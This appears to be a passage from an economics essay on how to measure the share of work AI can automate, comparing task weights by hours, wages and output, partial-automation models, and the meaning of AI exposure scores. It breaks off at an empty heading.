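A count of tasks changes whenever somebody splits an entry on the list, so most analysts weight tasks by something they can estimate separately: the hours people spend, the number of people, what employers pay, or how much the work adds to output. The weights suit different questions. In the five-task economy, where AI does data entry and customer correspondence, they give these results:

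| Weight | Question | Automation share |
|---|---|---|
| None (a plain count) | How much of the list can AI do? | 40% |
| Hours | How much working time could AI take over? | 60% |
| People | How many workers do tasks that AI can do? | 60% if everyone specialises and works the same hours |
| Wages | How much do employers pay for work that AI can do? | 30% |
| Effect on output | How much of output depends, at the margin, on that work? | 30% if pay matches what the work adds |

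A plain count is useful for testing how many kinds of work a model can handle, but it is a poor guide to the economy because a small number of tasks take up most of the work. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) divides American employment and pay among 8,491 tasks. The top 1%, about 85 tasks, accounted for 22.6% of the wage bill, and the top 10% for 66.3%. An AI system that did everything except that top 10% would score 90% by count but only 34% by wages. Part of this concentration reflects the size of occupations, since a task in a large occupation has a large wage bill.

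Counting people gives the same answer as counting hours only if everyone works the same number of hours. Suppose six part-timers do the data entry for five hours each, while everyone else works ten hours on a single task. The economy now has 13 workers, and nine of them do work that AI can do, so the share by employment is 69%.

When workers each do a mix of tasks, an analyst also needs a rule for which workers to count, such as those with at least half of their tasks automated. The result can depend heavily on the cutoffs chosen. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) looked at which work activities appear in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Almost no American workers had half of their work represented when an activity had to make up 1% of the chats to count, but almost all did when the cutoff was 0.01%.

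The wage share equals the hours share times the ratio of average hourly pay for automated work to average hourly pay for all work. In the five-task economy, automated work pays $20 an hour and the average is $40, so the wage share is half the hours share. In real data, the wage share can be larger than the hours share. Bouquet and Sheffi used ratings of which tasks people could do in half the time with software built on language models. These tasks took up 42% of American employment but 51% of pay, so they paid about a fifth more than average. The tasks that AI couldn't speed up this much, many of them manual, took up 43% of employment and 34% of pay.

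Those wage figures apply one hourly rate to everything a person does, because the data give pay by job, not by task. If a lawyer who earns $80 an hour spends two hours filing, the filing gets a weight of $160, though a clerk who earns $20 an hour would do it for $40. The $160 weight makes sense if AI would free the lawyer for two more hours of legal work, but the $40 weight is better if the firm could just as easily hire a clerk.

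### Why pay approximates the effect on output

Nobody can observe Davidson's more precise weight, the elasticity of GDP to a task, for thousands of tasks, but in an efficient economy it should equal the task's share of costs. This follows from Hulten's theorem (Hulten, 1978). *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) states that, under the theorem, a small percentage improvement in one producer's productivity raises total output by that percentage times the producer's sales as a share of GDP. If only the producer's labour becomes more productive, the relevant share is the producer's spending on that labour as a share of GDP.

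To derive the version for tasks, let Y be total output in dollars, x_i the amount of task i that people do, and p_i the pay per unit of that task.

1. Employers buy more of the task until one more unit adds exactly what it costs, so ∂Y/∂x_i = p_i.
2. If people become 1% more productive at the task and nobody changes jobs, the economy gets 0.01 × x_i more of it. This adds p_i × 0.01 × x_i to output.
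3. Dividing by Y gives the percentage rise in output, which is 1% × (p_i × x_i / Y).

The term in brackets is the task's cost as a share of output, which is 15% for data entry.

People may change jobs once data entry gets easier, but the derivation can leave this out when the changes are small. In an efficient economy, an hour of a particular worker's time is worth the same in every use that employers might reasonably put it to, so moving a few hours from one use to another makes almost no difference to output. This is an instance of the envelope theorem. For the same reason, the result for small changes doesn't depend on how firms reorganise or how easily one task can replace another.

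The derivation requires both the efficient allocation that Davidson assumes and competition, so that nobody can push prices or pay away from what the work adds. Where both conditions roughly hold, there is a good case for wage weights in a takeoff model. Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of the theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to forecast AI's effect on productivity.

### Where pay is a poor guide

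Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, and automating a task is a large one. Suppose AI makes people much more productive at data entry, and the freed workers move to other tasks where they produce output worth their old wage. The gain then depends on how well extra data entry can substitute for other work. The table compares two cases. In one, employers always spend 15% of their money on data entry, however cheap it gets. In the other, every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each task, so extra data entry adds nothing without more of the other tasks.

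| Productivity in data entry | Rise in output, fixed spending shares | Rise in output, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Twice as high | 11% | 8% |
| Ten times as high | 41% | 16% |

For the 1% improvement, the weight of 15% gives the right answer in both cases. For the tenfold improvement, the gains in the two cases differ by more than a factor of two, and the wage data can't be used to tell which is correct. With fixed proportions, the tenfold improvement cuts the cost of the same output from $4,000 to $3,460, so the same resources produce 16% more. Even free data entry would raise output by only 18%. Baqaee and Farhi describe economies with fixed spending shares as a very special case, in which the original weights remain exact for changes of any size (measured in logarithms).

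The weights can change a lot. Oil sales, for example, rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, as a series of shocks cut supply. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, estimates that the theorem would have understated the importance of these shocks by a factor of about three.

Cheap but essential work creates a similar problem. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of about 4% of American GDP. A 1% loss of productivity would do about the same damage in either, but a large loss would do far more in electricity. Some tasks are essential in the same way. Suppose the five-task economy also needs an hour of safety checks at $20, or 0.5% of the wage bill. AI that does everything else scores 99.5% by wages, but the employer can't sell anything until a person does the checks.

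Pay can also differ from what the work adds to output. Suppose the negotiators work for a firm with little competition, which shares its profits with them and pays $80 for an hour that adds $60. Negotiation then gets a weight of 20% by wages, but only 15% by its effect on output. An employer that faces little competition for workers might instead pay $15 for an hour that adds $20, which makes the wage weight too low. Baqaee points out that market power and taxes also make the gain from automating a task depend partly on which jobs the displaced workers find. If an hour of work is worth more in one firm than in another, moving people between the two changes total output.

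Weighting tasks by wages gives unpaid work no weight. Suppose people in the five-task economy also spend 20 hours planning meals and doing their families' paperwork. The automation share by hours falls from 60% to 50% if AI can do none of this work, and rises to 67% if it can do all of it. The share by wages stays at 30% either way. That may be acceptable in a model of GDP, which also leaves out most unpaid work, but it is odd in a measure meant to cover all cognitive tasks.

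### Estimating how long tasks take

O*NET's *Task Ratings* use only three scales, importance, relevance and frequency, and researchers have tried to get from these to time in several ways.

Importance ratings are a doubtful substitute for time spent. O*NET asks workers to rate a task's importance to their occupation from 1 to 5, but doesn't define "important". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that sterilising instruments and cutting hair both have high ratings for barbers, though they probably spend far longer cutting hair.

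Tomlinson and colleagues weight each task by 2 raised to the power of its importance rating, multiplied by its relevance, which is the fraction of workers who say the task is part of their job. Each extra point of importance therefore doubles the weight. If everyone in an occupation does two tasks, rated 5 and 3, weights proportional to importance would be 62.5% and 37.5%, while these weights are 80% and 20%. Tripling the weight for each point would make them 90% and 10%. They justify the doubling by intuition, because they think the five points cover too wide a range of importance to be treated as evenly spaced. They use the results mainly to compare occupations, which is probably safer than reading them as shares of working time.

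Bouquet and Sheffi weight tasks by frequency instead. O*NET sorts how often workers do a task into seven bands, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi convert the bands into yearly counts, such as 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more", and include zeros for workers who never do the task. They divide each task's average count by the total for the occupation. They applied this method to 12,495 tasks and kept 11,775 after removing unreliable estimates. By this measure, the three most frequent tasks make up 31% of an occupation's work on average.

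These are shares of time only if every task takes the same amount of time to do once. Suppose an analyst has two tasks: answering a query every hour, which takes two minutes, and writing a report 24 times a year, which takes eight hours. Queries make up 99% of the job by frequency but 27% by time.

Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much this matters by assuming that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. They think a ratio of more than ten to one is unlikely. But the ratio in the example is 240 to one, and a report that takes a day is not unusual.

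Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to estimate the missing durations. When they asked a language model how long each task takes, the answers added up to more time than people work. So they asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and used the answers to rank the tasks within each occupation. They then used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that meets a set of constraints, to choose durations that fit both the ranking and a seven-hour working day. The estimates cover nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. In 64% of the occupations, the constraints conflicted and they had to drop part of the ranking.

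To validate the estimates, they asked 52 workers from five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, to compare pairs of tasks from their own jobs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 75% to 83% of pairs. A typical worker agreed with the group's combined ranking about as closely as the estimates did.

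This is decent evidence that the tasks are in the right order, but much weaker evidence for the hours assigned to them, because knowing that a report takes longer than a query doesn't show whether it takes twice as long or 240 times as long. The constraints narrow the possible durations, but durations other than the researchers' estimates also fit them. For the average occupation, the most different alternative they found differed from their own estimate by about 1.5 hours in total across all tasks in a seven-hour day.

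The time weights change which jobs look most exposed to AI. Of the 25 most exposed occupations under the older weights for core and supplemental tasks, 11 drop out. Nine of those are clerical or customer service jobs. Quick transactions, such as updating a record, make up much of these jobs' task lists but a smaller share of the working day. The replacements for the 11 include economists, judicial law clerks and actuaries.

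Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared their time estimates with O*NET's ratings. In 504 of the 876 occupations, ranking tasks by importance gave a significantly similar order to ranking them by estimated time. Frequency rankings were significantly correlated with the time rankings in only 131 occupations. The correlation in those was negative on average, so the tasks people do most often tended to take up less of their time. If that is right, Bouquet and Sheffi's shares are probably wrong for many individual tasks, though their totals for large groups of tasks could still be roughly correct.

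### One job advert in the UK Civil Service

Job adverts describe particular posts instead of whole occupations, but they rarely say how long each duty takes. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies. The researchers averaged eight language models' estimates of how much of each task current AI could do. To estimate time, they assumed that employers list the largest duties first and that each duty takes 75% as long as the one before.

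One of their examples is a human resources post with six duties and a 37-hour week:

| Duty, in the advert's order | Hours per week | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on HR issues | 11.25 | 0.68 |
| Engaging with stakeholders | 8.44 | 0.28 |
| Coordinating with customers | 6.33 | 0.31 |
| Communicating with senior leaders | 4.75 | 0.26 |
| Gathering requirements for automated solutions | 3.56 | 0.45 |
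| Designing and building automated solutions | 2.67 | 0.63 |

The post scores 0.444 when its duties are weighted by these hours. It would score 0.433 if all six duties took equally long. If each took half as long as the one before, it would score 0.493, because reporting would then fill about half the week.

The order of the duties can affect the score more than how quickly the hours fall. If the advert had listed reporting last and kept the other duties in the same order, the 75% rule would give a score of about 0.37. The post would then no longer be in the most exposed quarter of the Civil Service, which starts at 0.417, even though the work was the same.

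Ledingham and colleagues then convert the score into an annual salary value. They adjust their sample to match the Civil Service workforce, so this advert represents 1.449 full-time posts. At the average salary for similar posts, £47,770, these posts cost about £69,200 a year. Multiplying by the score of 0.444 gives £30,701. The scores of 0.433 and 0.493 would give about £30,000 and £34,100.

Adding up the same calculation for the whole workforce gives £7.54 billion out of a salary bill of £21.08 billion, or 35.8%. Ledingham and colleagues present this as the amount of work that AI could technically do, and don't expect the government to save that much. Mistakes about the order of duties may partly cancel out across so many adverts, but not if recruiters share a habit, such as listing the most impressive-sounding duties first.

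For the Civil Service as a whole, weighting by staff instead of salaries gives almost the same result, 36.3%, because exposure varies little with seniority. Average scores by grade range only from 0.30 to 0.37. In the five-task economy, by contrast, the choice between staff and salaries doubles the figure.

### Whose wages count

Most of this research combines O*NET's descriptions of American jobs with American pay, but Davidson's $10 trillion figure is a share of what workers earn worldwide. People in poorer countries do a different mix of work and earn much less, so American weights may be wrong for a global estimate.

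Suppose people in a second country spend 200 hours on customer correspondence at $3 an hour. Adding them to the five-task economy brings the total to 300 hours and $4,600 in wages. AI can do 87% of the combined work by hours but only 39% by wages, because the second country accounts for two thirds of the hours and 13% of the pay. Prices are usually lower in poorer countries, so an analyst might adjust wages for what they buy locally. If $3 buys as much there as $9 would in the richer country, the wage share rises to 52%. Unadjusted dollars are probably better for estimating what AI companies could earn, and adjusted dollars for comparing how much the two countries produce.

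Wage weights are also open to the moral objection that they value work by what it pays. An hour of legal analysis counts four times as much as an hour of data entry, and an hour of the same correspondence counts nearly seven times as much in the richer country as in the poorer one. If an employer pays women less than men for the same task, the women's work counts for less. Pay also depends on what customers can afford, so work for wealthy customers tends to count for more than equally useful work for poor ones.

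One reply is that the weights measure what work costs, or what a little more of it would add to output, not what the work or the people doing it deserve. That is a fair defence of using the weights in an equation for GDP, but a weaker defence of using the same percentage to describe how much AI will affect workers. When tasks are weighted by wages, automating ten hours of legal analysis counts for more than automating all 30 hours of data entry, though three times as many people may lose their work.

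For that purpose, an analyst could give more weight to a dollar lost by a poorer person. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar matters four times as much to someone on $20 an hour as to someone on $80. If everyone works the same number of hours, this weighting exactly cancels the difference in pay, so everyone's hours count equally. An analyst who accepts that assumption should measure the effect on workers by hours, which gives 60% for the five-task economy, even if 30% is the right figure for a model of output.

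## Tasks that AI does only in part

So far, AI has done each task in the five-task economy either fully or not at all. Suppose AI also halves the time that legal analysis takes, from 10 hours to 5. Legal analysis has a weight of $800 in the $4,000 wage bill, and AI already does data entry and correspondence, which together have a weight of $1,200. The automation share by wages stays at 30% if legal analysis scores 0, rises to 40% if it scores one half, and rises to 50% if it scores 1.

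Scoring the task 0 leaves out $400 of work that the employer no longer needs a lawyer for, while scoring it 1 counts as automated another $400 of work that the employer still pays a lawyer to do. "AI halves the time" can describe quite different arrangements, so one half may not be the right score either.

### Time, cases and cost

Suppose the 10 hours of legal analysis cover ten contracts, and AI costs $8 for each contract it works on. The table compares three ways of using it, each producing work as good as the lawyer's.

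| Arrangement | Time saved | Contracts done without help | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts all ten analyses, and a lawyer spends half an hour finishing each | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| AI does five average contracts alone | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| AI does the six shortest contracts alone, which used to take 3 hours in total | 30% | 60% | 24% |

The score could come from any of the three columns. The share of time saved is useful for questions about working hours. The share of cases done without help shows how much work could continue if no lawyer were available, but it overstates AI's contribution if AI gets the easy cases. Cost at equal quality is probably the best choice for a takeoff model, because employers automate to save money. But a score based on cost rises whenever computing gets cheaper, even if AI's abilities stay the same.

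All three need to include the time people spend checking and repairing AI's work. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer an hour, checking AI's analysis takes 15 minutes, and 80% of the analyses are right. If the lawyer redoes the wrong ones from scratch, the average contract takes 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, a saving of 55%. In general,

share of time saved = success rate − checking time / original time

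which here is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. If only 20% of the analyses were right, the result would be −5%, so the lawyer would do better to work alone and the score would be 0.

When work takes as long to check as to do, AI with a 99% success rate saves no time under this formula if somebody checks everything. Once the employer trusts the AI enough to stop checking, the saving jumps to 100%, even if the AI has not improved.

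### When partial automation is cheaper

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat the degree of automation as something a firm chooses. Their application is computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. In simplified notation, a firm that uses AI for a task pays

cost = [δ × (1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × L + K

L is the cost of the task when people do all of it, and δ (delta) is the share of their time spent on visual work. r is the fraction of that visual work that AI takes over, and K is the cost of building and running the AI. Making the system more accurate raises both r and K.

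Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year on inspecting parts, and 60% of the inspectors' time is visual work.

| | Labour | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| AI does 80% of the visual work | $52,000 | $30,000 | $82,000 |
| AI does all the visual work | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

Partial automation is cheapest here because automating the last fifth of the visual work would save $12,000 in labour but add $20,000 to the cost of the AI. In the bottom row, which Li and colleagues would call full automation, people still do the 40% of the task that isn't visual, so an analyst scoring the whole task should enter 0.6, not 1.

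To get from accuracy to r, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a part could have any of eight equally likely faults. An inspector needs three yes-or-no questions to identify the fault, since each answer halves the possibilities. If AI narrows the eight down to two, one question is left, so AI has done two thirds of the work. The general formula is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

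where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has finished, and H_req is what remains after a typical worker has finished, because workers make mistakes too. If AI is at least as accurate as the worker, r is 1.

The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person must resolve. Psychologists have found roughly this pattern in experiments where people choose quickly between options. It is less certain that a radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses looks at the scan for only a third as long. The cost equation also has no separate term for checking the AI's work.

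The higher a model's accuracy already is, the more data and computation it takes to improve it further. Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted a curve to the results. For a choice between two categories, the fitted curve implies that a small training run would save 80.4% of the visual labour, and that a run with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation would save 91.1%. With 500 categories, the same increase would raise the saving from 35.1% to 75.1%.

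They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy. A survey of 3,778 people supplied typical error rates, and GPT-4o estimated how many visual decisions each task involves. If every firm has to build its own AI, it pays to automate 10.8% of visual work, measured by labour costs. Full automation of the visual part accounts for 2.4 percentage points and partial automation for the other 8.4. Counting only full automation would therefore capture less than a quarter of the total.

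The results are very different if everyone who does the same task can share one system. It then pays to automate 99.6% of visual work, 95.8% fully and 3.8% in part. In the factory example, if ten identical factories split the cost of the AI, full automation is cheaper than partial automation, at $45,000 per factory instead of $55,000.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their figures support this much better for firms that build AI alone than for firms that share it. Firms that use a general-purpose language model already share most of its development cost, so they may be closer to the sharing case, though many still pay to adapt the model to their own work. Some tasks would remain partly human even with a fair amount of sharing. In the paper's model, when each industry shares its systems, zoologists still do over a quarter of the work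 of classifying animals, which involves about 260 categories.

### Davidson's hundred tasks

Davidson uses lowest-level subtasks to avoid the need for partial credit, but the *Takeoff speeds report* still has to deal with larger tasks that AI could do in part. Davidson's example is giving a presentation. AI might be able to write the slides from a plan in a suitable format, but producing that plan could take someone so long that using AI isn't worthwhile.

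A footnote gives a toy model of this, with 100 low-level tasks and larger tasks that each need 90 of them. Using AI for part of a larger task is practical only once AI can do 80 of its 90 low-level tasks. AI becomes able to do the low-level tasks one at a time, in random order.

Davidson describes the outcome in words, but it is easy to calculate. When AI can do 89 of the 100 low-level tasks, it can do an average of about 80 in any set of 90. So a typical larger task shows no change until AI can do about 89% of the low-level tasks. Some larger tasks change a little earlier. If there are many of them, each needing a random 90, the pattern is as follows:

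| Low-level tasks AI can do | Larger tasks where using AI is practical |
|---|---|
| 80 | Almost none |
| 85 | Under 1% |
| 87 | 12% |
| 88 | 34% |
| 89 | 71% |
| 90 | 100% |

When AI can do 90 of the 100 low-level tasks, it can do about 90% of each larger task but complete almost none of them. Even when it can do 99, nine out of ten larger tasks still need a person because they include the one low-level task AI can't do. An analyst would then report 99% automation if partly done tasks get partial credit, but 10% if only completed tasks count.

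The toy model gives a numerical example of Davidson's argument that the 20% mark may be close to the 100% mark. If a low-level task counts only when it is practical to use AI for it, the share passes 20% when AI can do about 88 of the 100 tasks, leaving about 12 it can't do.

Randomizing the order in which AI learns the low-level tasks makes very little difference. Each larger task needs 90 of the 100 low-level tasks, so AI that can do any 90 of the 100 can do at least 80 of those that any larger task needs. Whatever the order, every larger task starts to change when AI can do between 80 and 90 of the low-level tasks.

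The overlap between larger tasks matters much more. Suppose each larger task needs only 9 of the 100 low-level tasks, and partial automation is practical once AI can do 8 of the 9. By the time AI could do 70 low-level tasks, about 18% of larger tasks would have changed, compared with none in Davidson's version. Real jobs probably don't share 90% of their components, unless the components are very general abilities such as reading or planning.

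The 80-of-90 threshold matters most. If partial automation were practical at 45 of the 90, a typical larger task would start to change when AI could do about 50 of the 100, and the 20% mark would come much earlier. Davidson gives no evidence for the figure of 80 and presents the model only as a concrete way to think about the argument.

### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a reason why partial automation might be practical much sooner and could arrive in jumps. In their model, a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it, checking each attempt until one is right. If each check takes time t and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected time for an AI step is t / q.

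AI can also do several steps in a row, with one check at the end. This saves the worker the checks in between, but the chance of success falls with each added step, because the chances for the individual steps are multiplied together. For example, AI might find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist would read only the report.

One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
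|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, only step C is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units of time, 9% less than the 39 it takes entirely by hand. If the same AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the end of step C, an attempt succeeds 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 25.7% of the time. The worker needs about 3.9 attempts on average, and each takes 4 units, so the job takes 15.6 units, 60% less than by hand.

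A chain this unreliable is worth using only if the final check is quick and catches every mistake. If the worker had to check all three steps on each attempt, the expected time would be about 127 units, far longer than doing the work by hand. Demirer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, but an AI that misreads a contract once may well misread it the same way again.

The order of steps matters too. In another example, two steps are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job is fastest without AI. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both with a single check. AI is then involved in half the steps, but by the model's figures this saves only 13% of the time. The two jobs would look the same in a list of tasks that leaves out their order.

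As AI improves, the best arrangement can change suddenly. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until a measure of the AI's quality reaches 0.5, then uses it for one step, and adds the second step at about 0.92. At that point, a yes-or-no count of the steps involving AI doubles, but the firm's cost is the same immediately before and after the change, so a score based on cost would rise smoothly.

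To test the chaining model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET tasks with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. A language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Tasks done with AI appeared next to each other more often than they would by chance, but the average run was only 1.45 tasks long. They also clustered in a collection of business processes ordered by practitioners, though the runs were even shorter. Among similar tasks, those with a neighbouring task that involved AI were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI themselves. This fits the chaining model, although neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the comparison doesn't capture.

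The short runs are also weak evidence against a threshold as high as Davidson's. People evidently find it worthwhile to use AI for isolated tasks, but an O*NET task may contain many of Davidson's low-level tasks, and a worker who asks a chatbot for help hasn't necessarily automated anything.

### Quality that multiplies

Checking and trying again can fix a failed step, but sometimes a step is done badly without failing. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* traces the standard model of this problem to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the product's value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. Someone who does each of ten steps 4% better produces 48% more value, since 1.04^10 is about 1.48. If AI does nine steps perfectly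 but the tenth half as well, the product loses half its value, though the equally weighted average quality of the steps is 95%.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker has limited time to divide among tasks. Suppose a worker has 10 hours for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Splitting the time equally gives an output of 5 × 5 = 25. A machine that does one task at a quality of 4 would fail a test of whether it matches human work on that task, but it lets the worker spend all 10 hours on the other, which raises output by 60%, to 4 × 10 = 40.

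The example relies on the optimistic assumption that quality doubles when time doubles. If doubling the hours raised the quality of the remaining task only from 5 to 6, the total would be 24, and the firm would do better without the machine. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the benefit of automating the others. Pay can rise under partial automation because the tasks left to people become more valuable.

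### The last ten percent of a job

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that 10% would grow into a better job and when the job would shrink.

The optimistic case combines O-ring production with growing demand. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy, and lower prices can bring in clients who previously went without a lawyer. Radiology is the favourite example. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides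 reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and explain the results. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, whose book the article quotes, argue that most jobs likewise consist of tasks that have to be done together.

The pessimistic case is that demand may not grow enough to keep everyone on full hours. If AI did 90% of the work at the same quality, customers would have to want ten times as much of the service. Suppose the price also falls by 90%. If each 1% fall in price raises demand by about 1%, demand rises tenfold and total human hours stay the same. If it raises demand by only about 0.5%, demand slightly more than triples and about two thirds of the human hours disappear. Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

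Workers can lose even when demand is strong. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effect on workers depends on which part of a job is automated. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work needs more expertise, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. If AI takes over the most expert part, more people can do the job, and pay may fall even as employment grows. Employers may also split the remaining tasks between workers. For example, a hospital could give one doctor all the consultations and hire someone else to monitor the AI.

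Radiology shows that a job can survive the automation of its best-known task, but it is limited evidence for the optimistic case. An ageing population has increased the demand for scans, and most of the listed products do one narrow thing, such as flagging a possible tumour. More general AI might also take histories, write reports and give explanations. The argument that the last 10% becomes more valuable applies only while AI can't do that part.

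Progress within that last 10% barely raises the automation share. When AI goes from doing 90% of a job to doing 99%, the job's score rises by only nine points, but each unit of output needs a tenth as much human time. A rise from 0% to 9% would hardly change how many people the employer needs.

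## Why exposure scores are not automation shares

Researchers who build exposure scores usually ask only whether AI could halve the time a task takes. If it could, the task counts as exposed, even if a person still does the other half of the work. This lets the researchers avoid deciding how to count partly automated tasks.

The most widely cited exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Economists still use them in 2026, and many published claims about how much work AI could take over are based on them.

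### How a task gets its score

A rater reads a description of a task from O*NET and imagines a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best language model. The model is assumed to reflect the technology of early 2023, so it can take in about 2,000 words and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The rater judges whether the worker could use the model to finish the task in half the time or less, at a quality where the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped.

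| Label | Meaning | Narrow measure | Middle measure | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI can't halve the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | The language model alone can halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | The model could halve the time with extra software | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The extra software doesn't have to exist, as long as it is easy to imagine someone building it. The researchers also use a label, E3, for tasks that need AI to handle images, and combine it with E2 in their analysis. They call the three measures α, β and ζ.

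An occupation's score is an average over its tasks, with core tasks usually counting twice as much as supplemental ones. Suppose an occupation has three core tasks, labelled E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks, labelled E1 and E0. The weights add up to 8, so the occupation scores 3/8 on the narrow measure, 4/8 on the middle one and 5/8 on the broad one.

Human raters classed 15% of all tasks as exposed on the narrow measure and 47% on the broad one. GPT-4's ratings of the same tasks gave 14% and 56%. By the human ratings, 3% of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed on the narrow measure, and up to 49% do on the broad one.

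Humans and GPT-4 labelled similar shares of tasks as directly exposed, but they often chose different tasks. The published figures imply that, out of every 100 tasks, humans chose 15, GPT-4 chose 14, and only about five were the same. They agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time, but choosing tasks at random at those rates would have produced about 75% agreement. They agreed considerably better on the broad measure.

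The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they often didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4's ratings depended on the wording of its instructions, and a slight change in wording lowered the average occupation's score on the middle measure from 0.33 to 0.26.

### What an exposure of 100% means

If AI halves the time for every task in the five-task economy, exposure is 100%, however the tasks are weighted. Yet people still work 50 of the original 100 hours and take part in every task. The automation share is 50% if the analyst counts time saved, and zero if the analyst counts only tasks done entirely by AI. If AI instead cut the time for every task by 40%, exposure would be zero, although employers would need 40 fewer hours of work.

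Eloundou and colleagues don't claim to measure replacement. They write that a high score "does not necessarily suggest that their tasks can be fully automated", and they don't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them. For example, they gave raters the task of an allergist prescribing medication, which they labeled E2 even though they explained that a person still has to make the final decision.

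The 47% from the broad exposure measure includes tasks that AI only speeds up and tasks that depend on software nobody has built, and it doesn't weight tasks by pay. Using it in a takeoff model in place of Davidson's 2023 estimate of less than 1% would wrongly imply that AI had already passed the 20% mark where Davidson's takeoff begins.

### From exposure to replacement

Other people's summaries of the scores often change the definition. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes exposure as the percentage of tasks that a language model can assist with, which is a looser test than halving the time. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes a measure based on GPT's task ratings as the share of a job's tasks that a language model can fully automate, which is a much stricter test.

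In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that generative AI could affect 40% of American GDP. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* describes the 40% as labour income "potentially exposed to automation". The prediction uses a scale from the 2024 version of the exposure study that is separate from the E labels. This scale rates how much of a task AI could complete at high quality, which is closer to automation, so the description isn't simply a misreading of the E labels.

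Acemoglu had used the same scale and arrived at 20%. The two economists gave different credit to the same ratings:

| How much of the task AI could complete | Original score | Acemoglu | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting share of GDP | 38% | 20% | 40% |

If legal analysis in the five-task economy were rated 50–90%, Arnon would count 70% of its $800 in wages, or $560, and Acemoglu would count none. According to Arnon, Acemoglu left out the whole category because he took the original score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of the task. Arnon's reading seems closer to the definition, though the 70% applied to every task in the category is only a guess at the average.

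Arnon counts 40% of current GDP as exposed to AI, but he assumes that automation will eventually be profitable for only 23% of that work. This brings the affected share down to just under 10% of GDP, so quoting the 40% as a forecast of automation overstates his own forecast by a factor of about four.

### The Iceberg Index

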